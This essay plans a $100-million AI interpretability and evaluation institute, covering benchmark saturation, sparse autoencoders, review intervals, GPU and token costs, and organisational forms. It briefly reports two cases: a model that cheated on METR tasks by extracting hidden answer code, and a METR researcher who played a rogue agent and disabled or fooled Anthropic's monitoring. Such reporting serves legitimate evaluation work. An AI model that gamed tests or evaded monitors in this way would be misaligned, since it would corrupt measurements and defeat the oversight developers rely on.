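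The estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could easily take a skilled person four. METR expects the longest listed times to be overestimates on average, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up among the longest. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human testers are a small, biased sample. METR itself has described how its tasks differ from real work.

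A more capable model may also find ways to cheat. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR saw the model extract hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. A task suite can therefore become useless for measuring one model while it still works for another that cheats less.

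A developer can also make a test suite less informative without meaning to. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models were in 2025, and that their topics were public. A company that trained its model on similar problems could raise the score without making the model better at other long tasks.

METR published an update with much longer tasks on 20 November 2026, more than six months after its notice about the 16-hour limit. The title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, The Information reported from the new figures that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that horizons double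 every 3.6 months. If the new suite worked well for tasks of up to four work weeks, horizons would reach its limit after two more doublings, or about seven months.

Experts who follow AI progress closely have also underestimated it. In January, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she had decided that this was much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The work-week horizon that METR measured is close to the top of her original range, although METR used a different task suite from the one she had in mind.

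### Saturation in mathematics and in real work

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned to be harder than existing tests. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the test is saturated, and Epoch agreed after the model solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The test had lasted 14 months, about as long as METR's suite. For three of those months, Epoch used a corrected set of 43 problems, because an audit had found errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath. When a test lasts such a short time, its errors may not all be fixed until it is nearly saturated.

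The pace of change affects even people who only summarise the evidence. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why the International AI Safety Report began publishing updates between its yearly editions. In about ten months of 2025, the best score on FrontierMath as a whole rose from roughly 10% to 25%.

Tests of messier work seem to be going out of date more slowly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they complete 23% of the time at least roughly doubled in seven months.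 Despite this fast progress, agents still failed more than half of the shorter tasks that autumn, when METR's figures reached a work week.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from figures like these that METR's chart badly misrepresents what AI can do in real work. The two sets of figures measure different things, since METR's tasks are self-contained and a script can score them. METR (2026) had warned that horizons vary between fields by orders of magnitude, and found them 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a computer screen. Planners can use this gap, because a suite of untidy tasks that agents mostly fail starts with a lower H and so stays useful for longer. But people have to judge the results, which costs more and makes the scores less consistent.

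### What happened to sparse autoencoders

Interpretability methods also go out of date, as the history of the sparse autoencoder shows. This method splits a model's internal activity into features that a person can understand. It is useful because a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, such as legal language and DNA sequences. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

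A sparse autoencoder is a small network that a researcher trains on the activity of one layer. It turns the layer's activity x into a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activity from the list as x̂. Training reduces the sum

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|fᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activity. The second penalises using many features at once, and the researcher sets λ to balance the two. If training goes well, one feature is active on DNA sequences and another on legal language, and the researcher can learn what each stands for by reading the texts that activate it.

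The early results were exciting. In October 2023 researchers at Anthropic split a layer of 512 units in a very small model into more than 4,000 features, most of which people could interpret. In May 2024 they extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers turned it up far enough, the model described itself as the bridge. That June OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, but when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the model's original activity, performance dropped to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. That summer Google DeepMind released more than 400 free autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, so researchers anywhere could try the method.

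In early 2025 several groups tested whether sparse autoencoders outperformed simpler methods on useful tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared them with ordinary probes on more than 100 classification problems, including ones with little or unreliable data, and found no consistent advantage. A Stanford team found that asking a model to discuss a topic worked better than turning up the corresponding autoencoder feature. In March Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a plain probe on the model's activity detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even kinds of request absent from its training data. Probes that used a small number of autoencoder features did distinctly worse on unfamiliar requests. The team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority less than a year after releasing its collection of them.

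Researchers kept using sparse autoencoders. In the same month, Anthropic described a game in which four teams looked for an objective that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Three teams succeeded, and sparse autoencoders were among the tools they used. Later in 2025, Anthropic used autoencoder features to study how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented being tested, and in December Google DeepMind released a second collection of autoencoders, for its Gemma 3 models. Peng, Movva and colleagues argued that year that autoencoders suit researchers who don't yet know what they are looking for, while probes are better for detecting something they can already name.

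By late 2026, sparse autoencoders are probably one tool among several. Anthropic's work on the global workspace relied mainly on another, the Jacobian lens. Few people would now start an institute around sparse autoencoders alone, though a donor might reasonably have done so in the summer of 2024.

Changes in the models explain only a little of this. Researchers must train new autoencoders for each model, and the cost rises with the model's size. But the critics ran their tests largely on Gemma 2, the family for which Google DeepMind had released its first collection of autoencoders. The method was already weak, and researchers discovered this by comparing it with cheap alternatives on tasks they could score. They could have made many of those comparisons in 2023. This is more encouraging for an institute than what happened to METR's suite, because an institute can find out early that a method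 is weak but can't stop a test from saturating.

### The argument for patience

A defender of the Janelia model could accept the points above and still want 15-year funding. They could argue that test suites are consumables, like laboratory chemicals, and that the lasting products are the theory of measurement, the software and a team that knows how to build good tests. On this view, only an institute willing to wait for results will pay for those products, because developers need answers before the next release and academics need papers before the next grant. Janelia exempts some work from its 15-year terms. Rubin and O'Shea expected tool-building and theory to evolve "on a less defined timeline" than research areas, because microscopes and dyes are useful whatever biologists study.

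METR's history is good evidence for this. It has replaced or enlarged its tasks, but it has kept the idea of rating them by human working time since March 2025. The curve that relates task length to success is older still, and closely resembles one that the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for tests taken by people. In Rasch's curve, the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Changes in AI models won't make that mathematics obsolete, though researchers may find that it fits the models badly.

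Skilled people also seem hard to replace. One task in METR's November update required models to design new evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This was only one task, and later models may do better. For now, the people who design tests are worth keeping even after their tests become outdated.

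Some of the work is slow. If the example institute wanted 50 new tasks of 160 hours each, with three experts attempting each one at $150 an hour, it would pay 50 × 3 × 160 × $150, or $3.6 million, and each attempt would take four working weeks. A team with a three-month grant would be tempted to guess how long the tasks take instead of measuring it. Long records are also valuable. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* names the shortage of tests that span many model releases as the main limit on its analysis. When METR moved to its enlarged suite, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. An institute that plans for the long term could keep a collection of open-weight models and run every new test on all of them, so that scores from different years would be comparable.

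The argument is weaker for software. METR built its own evaluation system, Vivaria, in 2023 and replaced it by January 2026 with Inspect, a free system from the UK's AI Security Institute that many other evaluators use. METR checked that the change made little difference to the results, and it has since built a platform called Hawk on top of Inspect, as METR's *Featured Research* describes. METR's experience with Vivaria presumably helped, but Vivaria lasted under three years. An institute that wants its software to last should probably add to a system that others already maintain.

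Study designs can also become outdated when the people being studied change how they work. METR has measured how much AI speeds up software developers by timing them on individual tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, which makes time per task hard to interpret.

Researchers can respond with measures that don't rely on a fixed set of tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR estimated horizons of between $0 and $3,300 for six AI models. A better agent doesn't hit a maximum score, because there may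 always be another 1% to gain. But contestants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, so further gains may become too hard for both humans and agents to find.

Long-term funding therefore makes sense for the institute, its people and theory, but much less for a test suite. METR managed all of these changes without promising anyone 15 years for a research area. Rubin and O'Shea also noticed that scientists with secure funding at Janelia drifted towards defending what had already worked. Early supporters of sparse autoencoders might likewise have been slow to run the comparisons that exposed the method's limits if they had held 15-year terms.

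### Review intervals for the example institute

The example institute can set a separate review interval for each kind of work instead of one term for everything. The intervals proposed below are based on how quickly comparable work has become outdated.

| Work | What makes it age | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for a particular model | The next model | At each release |
| Test suites | Models approach the hardest tasks | Every four months |
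| Studies of company practices and of open models' safeguards | New procedures and new models | Every six months |
| Interpretability methods | Simpler methods do as well | Every year |
| Shared software | Users move to another system | Every two years |
| Measurement theory and findings about a fixed model | Better theories or contrary evidence | Every three years |

Three of the ten projects need a review every four months and new scores at each model release: the comparison of released models, the study of written suspicion and the cyberattack tests. The projects on open models' refusals and on a developer's oversight of its agents need a review every six months. The Jacobian lens, the search for unwritten test awareness and the work on flattery need one every year. The patching software needs one every two years, and the study of when a small model learns the capitals needs one every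 three, because a result about a fixed model stays true. All 75 evaluation staff therefore have a review at least every six months, while interpretability projects have one at most once a year.

The four-month review can be short, since its main purpose is to decide when to start building the next suite. If a replacement takes eight months to build and horizons double every four, work should start when the best model's horizon reaches a quarter of Hmax, which is four hours for a suite that measures well up to 16 hours. Work that starts then can still finish too late. On METR's figures, the first model above four hours was Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, which METR added on 19 December 2025. The notice about the 16-hour limit followed less than five months later. An institute that began an eight-month build in December would have had no reliable suite for the best models for about three months,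 so starting at an eighth of Hmax would be safer.

Building test suites therefore has to be a permanent job. If a suite lasts 16 months and the whole team needs eight months to build its replacement, building takes half the team's time. If the suite lasts only 12 months, the share rises to two thirds, equivalent to 10 people on a team of 15. A proposal that budgets for one suite and then five years of testing leaves out a large part of the cost.

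The yearly review of an interpretability method should compare it with the cheapest alternative on a task with a known answer, such as finding an objective planted in an open model. People who did not develop the method should choose the task. If the method loses, the team could keep five people using it for exploration and move the other ten to other work. Reviewers can assess software by counting its outside users, and theory by asking scientists from other institutions whether anyone relies on it. Processors need replacing on their own schedule, which shouldn't determine how long a research project runs.

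The institute can still offer scientists five-year appointments if it ties them to the institute rather than to a project. When models saturate a team's evaluation suite, the team can then move to the next one, and nobody has to defend a test that is no longer useful to keep a job. Some people will still leave when their specialism is no longer needed. If the institute closes one 15-person project a year and gives five departing staff a year's salary of $250,000 each, it will spend $1.25 million, or 1.25% of its annual budget. The institute should state in its contracts from the start that any project may end at a review, and it should let staff publish partial results and apply for outside grants. This would spare them the worst of what Janelia's group leaders now face.

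## Budgeting for compute instead of laboratory equipment

An AI institute must also plan to replace its processors. Most are GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many simple calculations at once and run nearly all large AI models. Biology campuses now use GPUs in large numbers too, so spending on them may distinguish an AI institute less than a donor expects.

### Biology institutes need processors too

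Janelia's *High Performance Computing* describes a cluster of over 600 GPUs and more than 10,000 CPU cores in the campus's own data centre, plus cloud capacity. The computing team manages 25 petabytes of data. Scientists use the cluster to trace connections between nerve cells in electron microscope images, which can take up hundreds of terabytes for a single brain. In 2024 HHMI committed $500 million over ten years to AI projects in biology, centred on Janelia.

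Biohub, the research organisation that grew out of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, has a target of 10,000 GPUs by 2028, according to *Launching the first large-scale scientific initiative combining frontier AI with frontier biology*. Renting that many Nvidia H100s, a 2022 model, would cost about $258 million a year at late-November prices, more than two and a half times the example institute's entire budget.

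Evo 2 is a model that makes predictions about DNA, RNA and proteins and helps design them. The Arc Institute and its partners trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life, using more than 2,000 H100 GPUs for several months, and released the weights, training data and code. Goodfire then used a sparse autoencoder on Evo 2 and found features that match structures biologists already knew, such as the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of a gene.

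Nobody can take away Arc's access to Evo 2. An AI institute could get the same freedom by training its own language model, but that model would be far behind the frontier. Arc trained Evo 2 without owning the processors, which Nvidia provided through a cloud service. At November's prices, renting 2,000 H100s would cost about $4.3 million a month.

Biologists still need a lot of other equipment. Biohub (2026) is spending $400 million over five years on generating data and building new tools for imaging, measuring and engineering cells. Biology also needs specialists on site to feed flies, freeze samples and keep vibration away from electron microscopes, so the scientists who depend on them have a good reason to work in the same building.

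Compute needs specialists too, but researchers can use it from another continent. Scientists can also use some laboratory equipment remotely, by sending samples to American national centres for cryo-electron microscopy, which collect the images. But preparing a good sample is still hands-on work, while an interpretability experiment can be submitted as a few lines of code. To run a closed model, an institute also needs the model's weights, however many GPUs it has.

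### How long the equipment lasts

A well-maintained electron microscope commonly lasts ten years or more, often with a new camera partway through. DNA sequencers become outdated sooner. Illumina, the leading manufacturer, introduced major new machines in 2010, 2014, 2017 and 2022, and a laboratory that kept the 2010 machine for a decade would have paid far more per genome than its competitors. Some biologists have therefore had to replace equipment frequently for years.

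Cloud companies disagree about how long a GPU lasts. Bizety's *GPU Depreciation* reports that CoreWeave spreads the cost over six years in its accounts and Nebius over four. Many analysts thought six years was too long until rents for older chips began to rise. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although faster chips were already on sale.

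Rental prices kept rising, and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January. It is uncertain how much prices rose, since this article gives 35% for the H100 and the Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54%, both from the same data firm. The Russian article adds that the V100, almost ten years old, can still run some medium-sized language models.

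An old chip may be a poor choice for some jobs even if it still rents at a high price. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 can serve eight times as many AI agents as the H200 of 2024, and that the next generation will serve 2.2 times as many again, according to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). These estimates are calculated for agents with very long conversations, and in a real test with Kimi K3, the GB300 produced about half the calculated output. Its advantage in raw arithmetic is much smaller than eightfold, so interpretability researchers who run short sentences through a model would gain less from it.

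New models can also outgrow a server's memory. In July aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026) tested large open-weight models on a server with eight B200s, the generation after the H200. The server has 1.5 terabytes of fast memory and ran 24 simultaneous sessions of GLM-5.2. Later that month aistack tried Kimi K3, whose weights take up 1.4 terabytes. That left no room for the conversations, so aistack had to move to B300s, which cost around 20% more. An institute that had bought the B200 server in June to study the largest open model could not have studied the largest one in August on that server alone.

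A cautious AI institute would plan on using its GPUs for three years. They will probably still work after that, and someone may want to rent or buy them, but they may no longer have enough memory for the models the institute most wants to study.

### Owning or renting processors

An institute pays for its own machines even when nobody is using them, so a planner needs the cost of each hour of actual work:

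cost per useful GPU-hour = (purchase + running costs − resale) / (GPUs × hours × share of time in use)

IntuitionLabs (2026) estimates that a server with eight H100s costs $250,000 to $320,000 and one with eight H200s costs $320,000 to $420,000. The table uses the midpoints and a three-year life. It assumes running costs of $60,000 a year for electricity, space, repairs and a share of an engineer's time. The resale values are also assumptions.

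| | Eight H100s | Eight H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $285,000 | $370,000 |
| Running costs over three years | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| Resale | $40,000 | $70,000 |
| Net cost | $425,000 | $480,000 |
| Cost per GPU-hour, always in use | $2.02 | $2.28 |
| Cost per GPU-hour, in use 60% of the time | $3.37 | $3.81 |

The resale value of GPUs is hard to predict. *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) lists asking prices for used A100s from $2,000 in a Reddit comment to about $7,800 from specialist dealers, and nobody knows how many sold at those prices. But resale value has little effect on the hourly cost. If the H200 server were worth nothing after three years, an hour at full use would cost $2.62 instead of $2.28.

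Rental prices are public but confusing. The August figures below are median advertised prices that Akash Network (2026), a company that sells computing, took from an index of 69 providers. The November figures come from *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) in EconoTimes, a small outlet that doesn't name its index.

| GPU | August 2026, per hour | 28 November 2026, per hour |
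|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.38 | $2.95 |
| H200 | $4.47 | $6.88 |
| B200 | $6.22 | $9.52 |
| B300 | $7.98 | $10.85 |

The H100 probably did not get cheaper. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53 in the same week, so the two columns may measure different things. Prices also vary by provider. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists prepaid H100s from Amazon at $5.97. S&P Global Energy now publishes daily price assessments for all four chips, which should give institutes a better reference price for contracts.

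The break-even utilization is the hourly cost of owning a GPU at full use divided by the hourly rental price. For the H200 this is 2.28 / 6.88, or 33%, so an institute that keeps its H200s busy more than a third of the time would pay less by owning them. For the H100 it is 2.02 / 2.95, or 69%, which is hard for a research group to reach because GPUs sit idle while people think, sleep and rewrite their code. The newsletter thezvi noted in October that GPUs can be much cheaper to buy than to rent, which looks right for the H200 but doubtful for the H100.

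The conclusion about the H200 depends on prices that change quickly. At August's rent, the break-even was 51%. In July, before most of the rise in H200 rents, aistack found that owning and renting cost about the same per hour of use. Purchase prices may also have gone up since the estimates were made. If the server cost twice as much, $740,000, the break-even at November's rent would be 59%. If rents instead fell below $3.81, renting would have been cheaper for an institute that used its H200s 60% of the time.

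The formula also assumes that the institute can rent by the hour and pay only for the hours it uses. SemiAnalysis reports that hourly capacity had sold out in early 2026, and that half the providers it asked for 64 older GPUs had none left. Most rental business uses contracts of at least six months, and customers on those contracts pay for idle hours just as an owner does, so the fair comparison is with the cost of owning at full use. An owned H100 then costs $2.02 an hour, only 33 cents less than March's one-year contract price of $2.35, which is little compensation for the risk of being stuck with the hardware.

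Evaluators have another reason not to rely on hourly rental. A team that gets six days with an unreleased model can't spend two of them looking for processors to run its test computers and comparison models. Even when processors are available, a cheap rental may not last. Tom's Hardware's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* describes a consultancy that rented a server at half price on terms that let the provider take it back at any time, which the provider did within minutes of the last test.

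### Buying usage from a developer

For a closed model, the institute pays for each token the model reads or writes. Suppose the example institute runs each of 228 tasks, the number in METR's January suite, five times, and each run uses 3 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens (invented figures). Tom's Hardware lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

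cost per run = 3 × $4 + 0.2 × $20 = $16

cost of the suite = 228 × 5 × $16 = $18,240

The actual bill might be much lower, because developers cache text that the model has already processed and charge less for reading it again, $0.20 per million tokens in this case. Most of an agent's input is such text, since an agent normally resends the whole conversation at every step. In the consultancy's logs, it made up 96% of what the coding agents sent. At that share, a run costs about $5.06, ignoring any charge for storing the text, and the suite costs about $5,800.

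Longer tasks raise the bill faster than their length would suggest. If each step adds a tokens to the conversation, an agent that takes n steps sends a total of

a × n(n + 1) / 2

input tokens. With 3,700 tokens a step, 40 steps come to about 3 million tokens and 80 steps to about 12 million. Doubling the length therefore quadruples the input. The output only doubles, so a run costs $56 and the suite about $64,000. With the cache discount it would be about $13,000, slightly more than double the discounted bill for the shorter tasks. Software that summarises old parts of the conversation can reduce this further, but it may change how well the agent performs.

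Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows how much very long tasks can cost. It describes a test of 68 conjectures drawn from the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four solved none. At the $300 limit, one attempt costs about 19 times as much as a run in the $16 example.

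Epoch puts the cost of the benchmark run at roughly $20,000 (68 × $300), but the run cost more for GPT-6 Astra. According to a footnote in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), OpenAI had not yet published the model's price, so the testing software used the price of an older model, which was about half as much. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost between $545 and $572. If 65 attempts reached that limit, the run cost about $37,000. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the scores and rejected one solution because it had cost $405. An institute that tests unreleased models will often face the same uncertainty about price.

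Epoch also made further attempts with larger budgets and different software. These solved three more conjectures, and the total cost of all attempts passed $220,000. The extra attempts were useful because luck matters in tests like this. GPT-6 Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts but two others in only one attempt out of three, so a single run could easily have missed them. Five attempts at every conjecture, each with the $300 limit, would cost $102,000 per model. People and AI systems are also solving the conjectures quickly. Epoch AI (2026) counted 17 solutions by late October, which leaves fewer conjectures for future models.

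An institute that tests new models can't count on falling prices to lower its costs. Epoch calculates that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of scientific questions falls 13-fold a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. A researcher who needs only last year's quality can therefore wait and pay much less, but an evaluator has to test the newest model at its current price, often on longer tasks than the year before. An institute should still avoid prepaying for several years of usage.

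The institute can also pay other companies to run open-weight models, which is often cheaper than running them itself. At the ordinary hourly rate, the consultancy's four H200s would cost $440.88 a day to run a DeepSeek model, compared with $184 to $223 for the same work through DeepSeek's own service. Even the half-price rental came to about $221 a day, so it saved almost nothing compared with the service. The institute needs to run an open model itself if it wants to see or change the model's internal activity, or if the test material is confidential. It should probably use a host if it only needs to compare answers.

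### Using someone else's cluster

Many interpretability experiments are short, so a large model loaded on a researcher's private server is idle most of the time. The US National Deep Inference Fabric, led by Northeastern University, was designed to avoid this waste by keeping open-weight models running on shared GPUs. A researcher uses a laptop to describe an experiment, such as running the sentence about Italy with the stored France activity at one layer, and sends it to the service, which runs it and returns the scores. The next researcher uses the same loaded copy of the model.

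Sharing GPUs can save a lot of money. An H200 that one researcher uses 5% of the time costs $46 per useful hour on the figures above. If 12 such researchers share it, it is in use 60% of the time and the cost falls to $3.81 per useful hour. A shared service also lets small university groups study models too large to load on hardware they can afford.

The National Deep Inference Fabric began with a $9 million grant from the US National Science Foundation, and an institute with 60 people working on open models could overwhelm a service of that size. Researchers can use only the models the service has loaded, and they shouldn't send it a developer's confidential material.

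Public research clusters are much bigger. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol in England, has 5,448 Nvidia processors, and the US government's National AI Research Resource pilot gives American researchers time on machines from public laboratories and companies. Scientists usually have to apply for a share and wait for a decision, and the rules often limit who may apply. Applying and waiting is fine for a planned study of open models, such as training a series of small models to see when each learns the capitals, but not for a team that will get access to an unreleased model in a few days.

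The example institute could use these services for part of its work and offer one of its own. If it owned 240 GPUs and used them 60% of the time, about 840,000 GPU-hours a year would go unused. Outside researchers could use those hours, much as other scientists use Janelia's flies, if the institute's own jobs took priority.

### The cost of holding a developer's weights

Owned processors would be more valuable if a developer let the institute keep a copy of a closed model on them, but the institute would then have to protect one of the most valuable files in the world. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describe five security levels. The third is meant to withstand criminal gangs and most insiders. The fifth is meant to withstand the most determined attacks by the most capable states, and they thought reaching it would take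 years of further work and government help.

Even third-level security would require a separate machine room, cut off from the internet, and people to watch it at all times. A week has 168 hours, and after holidays and sickness an employee works about 35 of them, so filling one post around the clock takes five people. Two posts, one for the building and one for the network, would take ten people, who would cost $2.5 million a year at $250,000 each. Five security engineers would add $1.25 million. If isolated servers, inspections and practice attacks cost another $1.5 million, the total is $5.25 million a year.

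For very little money, the institute can make a large model's weights harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave the room. Kimi K3's weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes, would take about three hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit a second. At one megabit a second, copying them would take about 130 days, and the guards would have a good chance of noticing.

This restriction hinders interpretability research. If a model has 60 layers of 8,000 units each, and each unit's activity takes two bytes to store, the record comes to nearly one megabyte per token, so a modest experiment on a million tokens produces almost a terabyte. Researchers would have to analyse the recordings inside the room and could take out only small results, such as graphs and probe scores. The weights would therefore resemble a biology campus's microscope, in that researchers would have to visit an expensive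 facility to use them.

At most two of the example institute's ten projects would use the weights: the search for unwritten test awareness and perhaps the study of flattery. Spending $5.25 million a year to protect weights for $20 million of research is a poor bargain if the developer can let the institute's staff run experiments on its own servers. Holding the weights would also risk a disastrous leak that nobody could reverse. The institute should accept weights only if several more projects would use them, or if the developer can't offer remote access and pays for the security.

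### The example institute's compute budget

The institute can choose the form of compute that suits each kind of work. The compute budget below comes to $24 million, about a quarter of the $100 million total. If each of the 150 staff members costs $350,000 a year, including benefits and other employment costs, staffing comes to $52.5 million. That leaves $23.5 million for premises, outside experts, security and everything else.

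| Use | Form of compute | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and other experiments on open models | 30 owned servers with eight H200s each | $4.8 million |
| Agents on the largest open models | Six rented servers with eight B300s each, for half the year | $2.3 million |
| Training small models | Four runs a year on 256 rented H100s, 60 days each | $4.3 million |
| Tests of closed models | Purchased usage | $4.0 million |
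| Staff's own coding and analysis | Purchased usage | $2.3 million |
| Price rises and unplanned tests | Reserve | $6.3 million |

The example institute's 30 servers would hold 240 H200 GPUs, four for each of the 60 people who work on open models. Janelia, a biology campus, has more than twice as many GPUs. The H200 suits this work because researchers mostly run short texts through medium-sized models, so they wouldn't benefit from newer chips' advantage with long conversations. The eight H200s in a server have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, which isn't enough for Kimi K3. The institute therefore rents B300s for the largest models and can move to the next generation when the contract ends.

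Buying all 30 servers at once would cost $11.1 million in the first year, and they would all become outdated together. The institute should buy ten a year and rent the rest until it has 30. Each year after that, it would spend $3.7 million on new servers and $1.8 million on running all 30, and get back $0.7 million from selling the ten oldest, for the net cost of $4.8 million in the table. If H200s stop being good value, the institute can buy something else the following year.

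The $4 million for closed models would cover 20 full runs of the suite at $64,000 each. It would also cover testing ten models on 68 very long problems, with five attempts at each problem, at $102,000 per model. That leaves about $1.7 million for repeated attempts at the hardest tasks, on which Epoch spent far more than on its official run. The budget also assumes $15,000 per person for the staff's own coding, which the institute pays for itself instead of accepting free usage from a developer.

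The reserve is large because rents can change faster than an institute can revise its plans. Tunguz, a technology investor, reports that the rent for a B200 GPU rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks of spring 2026. If all rents doubled for a year, the two budget lines for rented compute would cost another $6.6 million, slightly more than the reserve. The institute could then postpone one of the four training runs, since a few months' delay wouldn't make models trained on known data less useful. It should protect the money for tests of closed models, because a developer may allow only a few days for testing and won't move its release to suit the institute's budget.

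## Choosing a form for the institute

A research campus is only one way to spend $100 million a year on interpretability and evaluation. A donor could also set up a temporary organisation to build one tool, expand groups that already do the work, pay for researchers who work inside AI developers, or support a government institute.

| Form | Real example | Size and money | Does best | How it tends to fail |
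|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent campus | Janelia | Over 350 scientists in 2019; $80 million a year at its opening | Slow projects and tools for other scientists | It outlives its research question |
| Focused research organisation | Lean FRO | Usually a few dozen staff at most and tens of millions of dollars over about five years | One tool or dataset by a fixed date | The goal goes out of date, or nobody maintains the product |
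| Larger existing evaluator | METR | About 35 staff; $71 million in new commitments | Starts at once with an experienced team | It can't hire as fast as the money arrives |
| Team embedded in a developer | METR at Anthropic | Six people, or about $4 million a year at the example institute's average cost | Sees internal models and records | The developer limits the scope and the published evidence |
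| Government institute | AISI and CAISI | £360 million in backing for AISI; about $10 million a year for CAISI | Works with state secrets and may gain legal powers | Politicians change its purpose or its access |

### What each form can absorb

A focused research organisation, or FRO, is a non-profit start-up that builds one tool or dataset within a fixed period and then closes or hands it over. The Lean FRO, for example, began in 2023 and develops the Lean language, which Epoch's Erdős test uses to check proofs. The form would suit the example institute's patching software, because the team would know when the software was finished. It would suit the evaluation work badly, because if a test suite lasts 16 months, a five-year organisation would need to replace its main product three times.

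Enlarging an existing evaluator is the quickest option, but no single group could use $100 million a year. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) estimates that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million altogether. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes METR's first large grant, which was about $17 million. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised commitments of around $71 million. At the example institute's average of $667,000 a person, 35 people cost about $23 million a year, so those commitments alone would fund METR at that size for three years.

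Epoch AI has grown too. Its *Funders* page lists $22.7 million in general support from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. A separate $600,000 grant in July was for compute. The example institute plans to spend 40 times that amount on compute each year.

Some donors can't use this route, because METR does not accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR seems to have tightened this rule, since *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, an undated post by its chief executive, Beth Barnes, describes accepting such donations within limits. Someone who became rich by working at a developer may therefore prefer to found a new institute, but that institute would have the conflict of interest that METR is trying to avoid.

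Embedded teams learn a lot for the money. METR's acceleration study at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people for 11 weeks, or about $350,000 at the example institute's average cost. The result was also surprising, because METR's Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

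METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes another study that required a researcher inside an AI company. A METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also monitored their notes, which stood in for a model's written reasoning.

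Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators permanently station inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But METR works at Anthropic by agreement, without the legal powers that bank inspectors have. The article also says that evaluators at the middle of Anthropic's three tiers may publish without the company's approval, so a new institute could aim for that tier before it asks to place staff inside the company.

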